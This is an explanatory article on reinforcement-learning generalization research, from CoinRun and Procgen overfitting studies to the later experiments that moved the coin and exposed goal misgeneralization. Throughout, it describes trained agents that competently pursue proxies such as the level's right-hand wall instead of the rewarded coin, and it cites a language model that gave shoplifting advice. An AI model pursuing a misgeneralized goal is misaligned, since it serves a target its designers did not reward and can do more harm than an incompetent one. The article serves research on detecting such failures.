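# Research on generalization in reinforcement learning as prior art for goal misgeneralization

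## What generalization and goal misgeneralization mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent, in a setting unlike the one it trained in, keeps its skills but applies them to something other than what its designers rewarded. AI safety researchers named this failure and reported it in game-playing agents in 2021 and 2022. Their games came from earlier research on how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. Researchers in that area had also documented many failures, some of which may have been goal misgeneralization described in other terms.

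### The vocabulary in one game

Nearly all of the examples in this section come from one game, CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a much simplified relative of Sonic the Hedgehog. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin is at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for getting the coin. An episode ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

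The *agent* is the program that controls the character, and the *environment* is everything it has to deal with. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen) and chooses an action. The rule that leads from observation to action is its *policy*. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. One run of the game from start to finish is an *episode*; OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, gives "trajectory" and "rollout" as other names for the same thing. The *reward* is the number that the agent receives at a given step, and the *return* is the total over the episode, usually with a discount on rewards that come late:

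return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which Cobbe and colleagues set at 0.999. An optimal player of CoinRun needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin, so a coin reached at step 50 counts for about 95 percent of its full reward and one reached at step 500 for about 61 percent. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

A *level* is one instance of the game, with its own layout. CoinRun uses *procedural generation*, meaning that an algorithm creates its levels. A number called the seed completely determines each level's layout, and there are 2³² seeds, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like.

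Discounting aside, the average return in CoinRun shows only how often the agent got the coin, not how it missed it, because the reward is so simple.

### Training and testing on the same levels

For years, most deep reinforcement learning researchers reported an agent's performance in the same environment where it had trained. To people in the rest of machine learning, where students learn early to use a held-out test set, this looks like a serious mistake. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) described it as a tendency to "train on the test set" and proposed a benchmark with separate Sonic levels for training and testing.

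There was a reasonable basis for not separating training from testing in reinforcement learning. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formal problem has no such stages. An agent simply acts and tries to collect as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) says that classical work used "generalization" to mean handling new states within the same environment. The popular benchmarks, Atari games and simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, suited that definition well enough.

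An agent could score highly while learning very little. Zhang and colleagues cite Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of button presses and then replays it without using the screen. As of 2015, it outperformed the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness to their evaluations, such as by occasionally making the game repeat the agent's previous action. Zhang and colleagues found that such measures do not reliably prevent or even detect *overfitting*, in which an agent does well on its training levels in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Their maze-running agents could all reach the optimal reward in training and still perform very differently on mazes they had not seen.

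Hence the move to separate levels. In a *zero-shot* test the researchers run the finished policy on levels outside the training set and allow it no further training there. (The Sonic benchmark was more lenient and gave each agent a million steps of practice on every test level. CoinRun gave none.) *Zero-shot generalization* is how well the policy performs under those conditions. The customary summary is the *generalization gap*, which Kirk and colleagues write as a plain difference of returns:

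gap = average return on training levels − average return on test levels

If the two sets of levels are identical, the gap is zero regardless of what the agent has learned, so the old practice could not have revealed this kind of problem. A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that presses buttons at random will probably have one too.

Cobbe and colleagues drew the test levels from the same generator as the training levels, which is called a *same-distribution split*. Karl Cobbe and others kept this split in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which presented Procgen, a larger suite with CoinRun as its first game. The usual Procgen protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the generator's full range. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*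 (2026) reports experiments that still use this protocol, with levels 0 to 199 for training and unlimited levels from 200 onwards for testing. An *out-of-distribution test* instead uses levels made by a different rule.

CoinRun's generator places the coin at the right-hand end of every training and test level. A policy that went to the right-hand end and ignored the coin could therefore score perfectly on both. Its generalization gap would be zero, and nobody could tell from the scores that it was ignoring the coin.

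### Lost skill, wrong goal, wrong reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the usual levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran to the end of the level without collecting it. The coin is the *intended goal*, which the designers reward and want the agent to pursue. The right-hand end is a *proxy*, which coincides with the coin's location throughout training but may not do so later.

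An agent can fail on the altered levels in two ways, both of which earn zero return. It may die or get stuck, which is a *capability failure*, or it may get past every enemy and pit to the far wall but miss the coin, which is *goal misgeneralization*.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed both a loss of capability and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It did not know the order at the start, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent lost its capability, got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead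 supplied a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly past all the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its past reward. Shah and colleagues wanted it to follow the bot for a sphere or two, notice the penalty, and then start exploring by itself.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, and they state explicitly that the system need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the system can still carry out the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise they would count it as a failure of capability.

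Both teams classify goal misgeneralization as a kind of generalization failure. One argument for giving it a separate name is that it can do more harm than other such failures. In the coloured-spheres environment, an agent that stood idle or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the wrong bot ended far below that.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the other argument, which concerns remedies, by imagining an agent that plans using one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what brings reward. Improving its model of the world will probably reduce its mistakes in new settings. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Methods that ordinarily help generalization might then have no effect or make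 things worse. This is a thought experiment, and the agents in CoinRun do not plan in that explicit way. Their behavior still gives the argument some support, because training on a wide variety of layouts was not enough to make them go for the coin. Varying the coin's position did help, however, so the argument does not count against all the older remedies.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from *reward misspecification*, in which the designers write the wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the agent scores on the reward as written. When the reward is misspecified, the agent behaves in an unintended way and scores highly; when the goal has misgeneralized, it scores poorly. Suppose that Cobbe and colleagues had wanted the agent to get the coin in CoinRun but had carelessly rewarded it for distance covered to the right. An agent that ran past the coin would then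 get top marks, and the fault would lie with the designers. The Sonic benchmark does reward distance, with 9,000 points spread over the way to the end of the level and up to 1,000 more for getting there fast, so an agent that heads right is doing what Nichol and colleagues rewarded. In the actual CoinRun, the reward is for reaching the coin, so an agent that heads right past it is not doing what Cobbe and colleagues rewarded.

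Identifying goal misgeneralization requires knowing what training rewarded, and sometimes nobody knows exactly. Shah and colleagues offer a possible example in InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps the model had learned to be informative above all else from questions where that did no harm. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, and may well have preferred such an answer. If so, the reward itself was at fault, and the example is not goal misgeneralization. The same check applies to any older experiment proposed as an early case.

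### Three questions for earlier studies

Langosco and colleagues wrote in 2022 that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work". But nearly all their environments were modified games from Procgen, a benchmark made to study generalization. They also cited the survey of generalization in reinforcement learning by Kirk and colleagues, and thanked Robert Kirk for comments on a draft.

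Much hangs on the word "focus". A phenomenon can turn up in a figure caption, or in a puzzled remark about one bad run, without being the focus of anything. The claim could therefore be true even if earlier researchers had watched agents chase the wrong target many times over. It is more useful to put three narrower questions to each earlier study:

1. Did it record competent behaviour towards a wrong target?
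2. Did its authors describe the behaviour in that way?
3. Did they treat it as different in kind from other generalization failures?

An earlier study that drew the distinction in kind would be strong evidence against the 2022 claim. If a study only recorded the behaviour, it would show that the phenomenon is older than its name, which is a weaker but still useful finding.

Researchers can describe goal misgeneralization accurately without distinguishing it from other failures. Shah and colleagues give an example from image recognition. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow in the picture, and found that the classifier called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow. Shah and colleagues list this as goal misgeneralization, with detecting snow as the misgeneralized goal. Ribeiro and colleagues knew what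 the classifier was responding to because they had arranged it, but the existing name for the problem, spurious correlation, does not separate skill from goal. Langosco and colleagues consider the two hard to separate in classifiers. They are easier to separate in a game, where an agent that jumps every pit but runs past the coin shows both its skill and its mistake.

Another reason researchers on generalization in games did not sort agents' failures by type is that they measured generalization as the difference between training and test returns. If an agent gets the coin on 95 percent of training levels and 70 percent of test levels, the 25-point gap could come from the agent dying, from it passing the coin by, or from both. Researchers can work on closing the gap without needing to know how many failures are of each type.

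*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) traces this distinction to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, the year CoinRun appeared, Christiano separated "benign" failures, where an agent stops being capable in a new situation, from "malign" ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish levels where pursuing the proxy is also the best way to reach the true goal from levels where it may not be. Only levels where the proxy and the true goal diverge can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. If a study includes no such levels, the fact that it found no goal misgeneralization is not evidence that its agents learned the right goal.

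Hindsight brings the opposite risk, because a reader who already has a goal in mind will see almost any failure as pursuit of that goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that an agent running right in CoinRun might be trying to reach the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just to move right, and they ran further experiments to distinguish the two explanations. An older paper that reports only an average return and one striking anecdote will seldom have enough evidence to do this.

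## Training on one set of game levels and testing on another

Researchers studying generalization in games usually varied some aspect of training, such as the number of levels or the size of the network, and measured how training and test returns changed. How much these experiments can reveal depends on where the test levels come from.

### Contexts, levels and the gap

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. This is enough to model a single level, but for a game with many levels, Kirk and colleagues use the *contextual Markov decision process*, which adds a context c. At the start of each episode, c is drawn from a set C with probability p(c) and stays fixed until the episode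 ends.

The context determines where things start in a level, how the world responds to actions, what the agent sees and what earns reward. Only the list of available actions is the same in every context. In CoinRun the context is the seed, which the agent never observes because it sees only the screen.

To test generalization, a researcher chooses two subsets of C, a training set C_train and a test set C_test. Let R(π, C′) stand for the average return of a policy π when the contexts come from the subset C′. Training may draw only on C_train, and its aim is a policy with the highest possible R(π, C_test). The generalization gap is then

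gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

This is the same subtraction as before, but the notation shows that the gap depends on both sets of levels as well as the policy. The same policy can have a gap of zero with one test set and a large gap with another. In Procgen, each game is its own contextual Markov decision process, with p(c) uniform over 200 seeds in training and over all seeds in testing.

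### Memorized mazes

Zhang and colleagues used a small maze game in which the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator. On the simplest type of maze, their best agents with convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole picture) scored the full 2.1 in training, however many mazes they trained on. On new mazes, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

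To find out how much an agent could memorize, Zhang and colleagues then made the training rewards partly random. In each training maze, every object's reward changed sign with some probability, and the result stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value, so an agent can do well only by remembering individual mazes. The convolutional agents still scored 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes, but −0.1 on new ones.

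An agent that runs out of time in a maze loses a point, so a return near or below zero could come from wandering aimlessly or from walking efficiently to objects that had been valuable in a similar maze. Only the second behavior would be a candidate for goal misgeneralization, and average returns like these do not distinguish it from the first.

Zhang and colleagues also compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in assumption that an object means the same thing wherever it appears. With ordinary rewards and 1,000 training mazes, both kinds scored 2.1 in training, but on new mazes the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones scored 1.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. When several policies fit the training levels equally well, this preference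 determines which one the agent learns.

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) studied tasks with continuous movements and found that agents overfit more when they had to work from natural images.

The maze study's practical advice was to keep separate training and test sets that are "statistically tied". This is sound advice against memorization, but it also means that any regularity the generator imposes on the training levels will hold in the test levels.

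### CoinRun's nine training sets

Cobbe and colleagues followed much the same plan on a larger scale. Eight of their nine agents trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth played a newly generated level in every episode, about two million different levels in all. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and evaluated each final agent over 10,000 episodes. They did this with a three-layer convolutional network used in earlier work on Atari games, and again with a deeper network, IMPALA-CNN. The figures below are percentages of levels in which the agent got the coin.

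| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
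| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the three-layer network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. That threshold for substantial overfitting is low, since the gap between training and test performance is still 12 points at 4,000 levels and 5 points at 8,000. The deeper network had closed most of its gap by 4,000 levels. With only 100 training levels, it did no better on the test than the smaller network, so the extra capacity helped only when the training set had some variety. An even larger version of IMPALA-CNN generalized better still, but with diminishing returns.

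Cobbe and colleagues then tested several remedies, most of them borrowed from ordinary machine learning, on a fixed set of 500 levels. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights in the network, clearly narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed it less and needed twice as many training steps. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, helped significantly. Data augmentation also helped. It covered random rectangles of the screen with random colors, a technique close to the domain randomization used in robotics. Combining augmentation, batch normalization and L2 regularization was only slightly better than using one of them, so Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the three may address similar causes.

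Randomness in the agent's behavior helped more than any of these. One version sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. Another gave the agent a larger bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that added randomness does not reliably prevent overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues reported better test scores, but they did not claim to have eliminated overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues had also seen slightly better test scores when they randomized the agent's starting position. The two studies also used different games and kinds of randomness, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary considerably between environments.

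### Procgen and the length of a level

Procgen has 16 games, which give a broader basis for conclusions about generalization than a single simple game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* recommends training on 500 levels for 200 million steps at the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps at the easy setting, which needs about an eighth of the computing power. Many later papers use the easy setting.

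In the main experiment, Karl Cobbe and the other designers trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. The agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels raised the return on the training levels. The reverse usually happens in supervised learning, because a larger training set is harder to fit. The designers suggest that the easier levels in a large set act as a curriculum, where the agent learns skills it can then use on the harder ones. Wider networks learned faster and scored higher on the test levels, while the three-layer network from the CoinRun study almost completely failed to train.

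They also imitated Atari games by giving the agent the same levels in the same order every time and ending the episode at the first failure. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the order of levels was random at test time, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cause of overfitting inside the agent. Algorithms such as PPO learn both a policy and a *value function*, which predicts future return. When agents learn from images, the two commonly share most of one network. Raileanu and Fergus argue against this because predicting the return takes more information than choosing the right action.

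In Ninja, a Procgen platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, two levels open with essentially the same scene, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The right move is the same in both, but a PPO agent finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Because later rewards are discounted, the black level has the higher value. The agent can only tell the opening scenes apart by their backgrounds. To predict value accurately, the network shared by the policy and value function therefore has to learn that black backgrounds mean higher value, which is true of those training levels but doesn't help on others. Researchers call this kind of dependence on irrelevant parts of the image observational overfitting.

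If this account is right, agents that generalize well should be worse at predicting value. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on sets of 200 to 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels had both higher test scores and larger errors in their value predictions.

Their remedy, IDAAC, gives the value function a separate network and trains the policy's network to predict the *advantage* of an action instead of value, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's usual behavior. It also trains the policy's network against a second program that uses the network's internal features to predict which of two moments in an episode came first. The policy's network learns features that make this prediction unreliable, and so it discards information about how much of the level remains.

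IDAAC averaged 163.7 on test levels across all 16 games, on a scale where PPO scores 100, compared with 139.7 for the previous best method designed for generalization. Another algorithm, PPG, scored higher than IDAAC on the training levels (144.5 to 132.2) but lower on the test levels (152.2 to 163.7).

Raileanu and Fergus mention that the agent's goal in Ninja is "always to its right". They treat this as a fact about the task that a good policy should use, and the link between a black background and a high value as a spurious correlation. This classification is correct for their tests, because the link between color and value breaks in new levels while the goal is still always on the right. If they had tested agents with the goal on the left, the goal's position on the right would have been a spurious correlation too. IDAAC does not protect against that, because an agent can keep heading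 right without knowing how much of the level remains.

### When a small gap means little

Kirk and colleagues include the generalization gap in their survey largely because so many papers report it, and they warn that it can mislead. An agent that plays randomly also has a small gap. If the test levels come from a different distribution, they may be easier or harder than the training levels, so a gap of zero doesn't imply perfect generalization. If rewards in the two sets are on different scales, the size of the gap may be meaningless. A method can also shrink the gap by making the agent worse on the training levels without making it better on the test levels.

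They recommend reporting test return first, on benchmarks built around a particular difficulty such as visual distractions or rare rewards, and using the gap as a supplement. They see the gap as useful because someone who needs assurance that an agent will perform about as well in deployment as it did in training might reasonably prefer a smaller gap to a higher test score. They also doubt that any single measure of progress exists, since a change that improves generalization in one setting could harm it in another.

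*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows how much the warning about random play matters in practice. Keshari used the score of a player that pressed buttons at random as a floor. On CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10, random play earned 3.28 on new levels. PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps earned 5.72, with a gap of 0.02. They failed to get the coin in more than four levels out of ten, though the gap alone would suggest almost perfect generalization. In Heist, a game about finding keys to reach a gem, agents trained for 25 million steps earned 6.94 on their training levels but 3.00 on new ones, slightly less than the 3.15 earned by random play.

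Even the way a finished policy is run can change the result. A policy gives probabilities for each action, and a researcher can either sample from them or always take the most probable action. In the game Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari also read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents (the family of methods that includes PPO). Nine of the eleven had no explicit setting for this at the point of evaluation. Keshari's agents were weak, most of them having had about a third of the usual training, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger agents.

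Procgen's designers had used a stricter baseline than random play. To find out what score was trivially achievable in each game, they trained a policy with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun this policy scored 5 out of 10. Since it couldn't see the coin, it most likely ran to the right and jumped often enough to survive half the levels. They used this score only to set the bottom of a scale for comparing games, but it also indicates how far an agent can get in CoinRun without knowing where the coin is.

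### The coin at the far right

Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so reaching the end and getting the coin are the same event. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on goal misgeneralization named after the game, states this formally. If R is the reward for getting the coin and R′ is the reward for first reaching the right-hand end, then R = R′ on all of the original levels, so the best policy for one is also the best for the other.

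Because R and R′ give reward at the same moments, training would have gone the same way if Cobbe and colleagues had wanted the agent to reach the wall and had added the coin as decoration. Adding levels doesn't help, since the coin was in the same place in all two million levels that the ninth agent saw. The methods that improved test scores might have changed which target an agent learned, through the network's inductive bias, but the results could not have shown this. An agent that gets the coin in 98 percent of new levels might be looking for the coin, looking for the wall or just heading right.

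A hypothetical example shows what the gap would measure. Suppose the coin is worth 10, rewards are not discounted, and two agents get the coin in every training level. The clumsy agent goes for the coin wherever it is, but dies in half of all new levels. The wall-runner always reaches the far wall without dying. When the coin is not at the far wall, the wall-runner still touches it on the way half the time, by luck.

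| | Training return | Test return, coin at far right | Gap | Test return, coin moved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agent | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wall-runner | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With the coin moved, both agents have a gap of 5, so judged by the gap alone, they generalize equally badly. On the original split, the wall-runner has a gap of 0 and appears flawless, so a researcher would choose it over the other agent even though it has the wrong target. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents mostly behaved like the wall-runner.

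Once the coin has moved, counting deaths would tell the two agents apart, and deaths are easy to count in a simple game. On the original split, however, the agent that runs to the wall never fails, so even a complete record of every episode would show no sign of its mistake.

The same paper by Cobbe and colleagues also includes CoinRun-Platforms, a game that scatters several coins at random across the platforms of a larger level. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin and 9 more for collecting them all. It has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so running right would not earn it much reward. Cobbe and colleagues used this game to confirm that overfitting also occurs in a harder setting. After 2 billion steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on the training levels and 2.2 on the test levels, while agents trained on about 410,000 levels averaged 15.2 on both.

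CoinRun-Platforms could not have exposed a preference for the right-hand wall either. Its coins are scattered during training as well, so an agent has no opportunity to confuse them with the end of the level. To catch an agent with the wrong target, a researcher needs two things that appear together in training and separately in the test. CoinRun doesn't meet this condition because its coin is at the end of the level in the test too.

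A same-distribution split can detect some wrong targets. Some coincidences, such as the black background in Ninja, hold only in the 200 training levels and will not hold in new levels from the same generator. An agent that had learned to pursue something because of such a coincidence would earn less return on the test levels, which would widen the gap between its training and test returns. The researcher would still have to watch the agent to learn what it was pursuing.

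### What a seed cannot vary

Kirk and colleagues criticized benchmarks of this type on broader grounds. Their survey lists 55 environments for testing generalization and sorts them by how a researcher selects levels. In some, the researcher can only pick a seed and can't see the other choices the generator makes. In others, the researcher can directly set features such as the color of an object or the strength of gravity. Some offer both. Seeded generation appears in 21 of the 55, including Procgen.

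Kirk and colleagues point out that with seeds alone, the only real decision is whether to train on one level, a limited set, or all of them. A researcher can't test whether an agent copes with one specific change, because no seed corresponds to that change. In the notation above, C contains no level with the coin in the middle, so no choice of C_train and C_test will produce one, and Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game itself.

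Researchers who can control an environment's features directly can run more specific tests. The survey gives the example of a simulation with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has only seen separately, which Kirk and colleagues call *combinatorial interpolation*. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 goes outside the training range, which they call *extrapolation*. They observe that if two features are tightly linked in training, a policy cannot learn that they can vary independently.

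The coin and the end wall in CoinRun are linked in this way, so the taxonomy can classify the moved-coin test as a new combination of a familiar coin and a familiar wall. However, Kirk and colleagues conclude only that linked features make every form of generalization harder. This implies lower returns, which would be equally true of an agent that plays clumsily and one that runs to the wall instead of the coin.

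They recommend that designers combine the two approaches, using procedural generation for variety while leaving the important features under the researcher's control. Two environments already do this. Obstacle Tower generates its floor layouts but lets the researcher set their visual appearance, and MiniHack lets the researcher specify as much of a level as they like and generates the rest.

In the surveyed environments, the starting arrangement varies from level to level in 42, the appearance in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. Kirk and colleagues attribute these differences partly to convenience, since changing the arrangement or appearance of a simulated world is easier than changing its physics. They call for more benchmarks in which the reward varies. In Procgen, only the arrangement and appearance vary, so an agent never has to work out a new goal for each level.

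### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen regularly. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the research on shared networks and uses the easy setting, with 200 levels and 25 million steps. Other work in 2026 used the same setting. Some researchers have made the test harder by holding out entire games. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that pick up new tasks from recent experience without changing their weights. According to the survey, an agent demonstrates generalization on Procgen by learning games that were absent from its training.

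Newer suites tend to emphasize speed and variety. Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid, both cited by the reasoning and learning benchmark *PuzzleJAX* (2025), run fast enough for very large experiments. Language models can now write the games. AI GameStore, a 2026 benchmark, generates games modeled on popular app-store titles and uses them to evaluate language-model agents. *PlayTrain* (2026) runs generated JavaScript games fast enough to train agents on them as well.

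The same design has spread beyond games. *DiscoGen* (2026) procedurally generates machine-learning research tasks and describes the generated environments in terms of contextual Markov decision processes. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents on easy tasks, hard tasks or both, and compared their results across the two difficulty levels. *Building2Building* (2026) offers a benchmark outside games and robotics, partly out of concern that a field that tests on the same few benchmarks for years may overfit to them.

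Whether a set of levels or games separates a target from whatever accompanies it depends on the generator's rules for placing things, not only on the number of levels or games. Researchers have paid much less attention to those rules than to the number of levels. *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a study of robot navigation, notes that nobody had systematically examined how the choice of map generator affects how well the resulting policy generalizes. However, Cobbe and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which Justesen and others trained agents on generated levels of several games and found that success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made the training levels.

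## The goal misgeneralization experiments on modified games

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that moved the coin in CoinRun to find out what agents were heading for, which the unmodified game could not show. It also reports three similar experiments on other Procgen games. Langosco and colleagues published a later version in 2022 under a new title and with further tests. In each experiment, an agent trained on levels where the intended goal went together with something else, and then played levels where the two were separated. The agents generally trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image.

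### Moving the coin

For CoinRun, Koch and colleagues left the training levels unchanged but put the coin at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The agent usually ran on to the end of the level, and it picked up the coin only when it happened to run or jump into it.

They then trained more agents with the coin at a random spot in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always at a random spot, and counted capability failures and failures of objective, their earlier name for goal misgeneralization. Failures of objective became rarer as randomly placed coins became more common in training.

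A very small share of random coins had a large effect. Commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a reader, adamShimi, pointed out that 2 percent was enough to cut these failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that capability failures had become more frequent, and guessed that the agents had learned that running right was not enough but could not yet do anything better. It may also be that going for a coin on an awkward platform is riskier than running past it. Either way, the average return alone would have understated how much the agents' target had changed.

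Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that had memory. They trained on about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues, and averaged their results over 10 random seeds. The agents still ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle, so neither PPO nor the lack of memory explains the failure.

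Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position in training, but they chose a random horizontal position within a stretch at the right-hand end of the level and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. Training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to learn to get coins anywhere in the level, probably because an agent that just ran to the wall would have missed some of its training coins.

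### How many coins an agent gets by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so a success rate in the moved-coin test means little without a control. *CoinRun* reports a replication in which an agent trained on the usual levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent.

For their control, Shah and colleagues tested their trained agent with the coin in place but invisible, and it earned almost exactly the same reward as when the coin was visible. This is the better control because the agent stays the same and only the coin's visibility changes. The 3.6-point margin comes from comparing two separately trained agents, which may differ by a few points just because one of them jumps more. It is therefore weak evidence that the coin attracted the agent at all.

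The same replication includes an agent that kept learning on the altered levels without any reward information. It got the coin 65.42 percent of the time, which *CoinRun* describes as more than a two-fold improvement. Only the margin over the baseline improved that much, rising from 3.6 points to 9.9. Still, the difference was clear in individual episodes. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down at the far end indefinitely with the coin to its left, while the other agent went back for it.

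### What more levels cured

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels with the coin in its usual place. The two agents trained on 100 levels completed 62 and 64 percent of the new levels. Training on 10,000 levels raised this to about 97 percent, and training on 100,000 raised it to over 99 percent. This agrees with the older results on overfitting, which also found that an agent trained on enough levels learns to get past obstacles it has not met before.

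But the extra levels improved only the agents' skill. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 100 million levels, and it ran past the coin. Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in one level out of fifty made a large difference to their agents. Adding levels helps agents learn to pursue the target only if its position varies across levels.

Training on more levels may even have made it easier to see that agents were pursuing the wrong target. Koch and colleagues list three preconditions for this kind of failure. First, the training environment must be diverse, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of moves will fail in a changed level. Second, a proxy must track the reward in training, and third, it must stop doing so in the test. An agent trained on 100 levels might well die before anyone could tell where it was going. Procgen was made diverse enough to produce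 robust skills, and that diversity also helped researchers see agents use those skills to pursue the wrong goal.

### Inside the CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned different proxies, although PPO uses the value function to train the policy.

To study the value function, the researchers compared its predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels influenced the prediction most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they warn that these maps alone cannot rule out some influence from the coin.

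To test the policy, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The predicted value was highest when the character was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it, so a policy that matched the value function would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The researchers conclude that the value function favored the wall, while the policy favored moving right.

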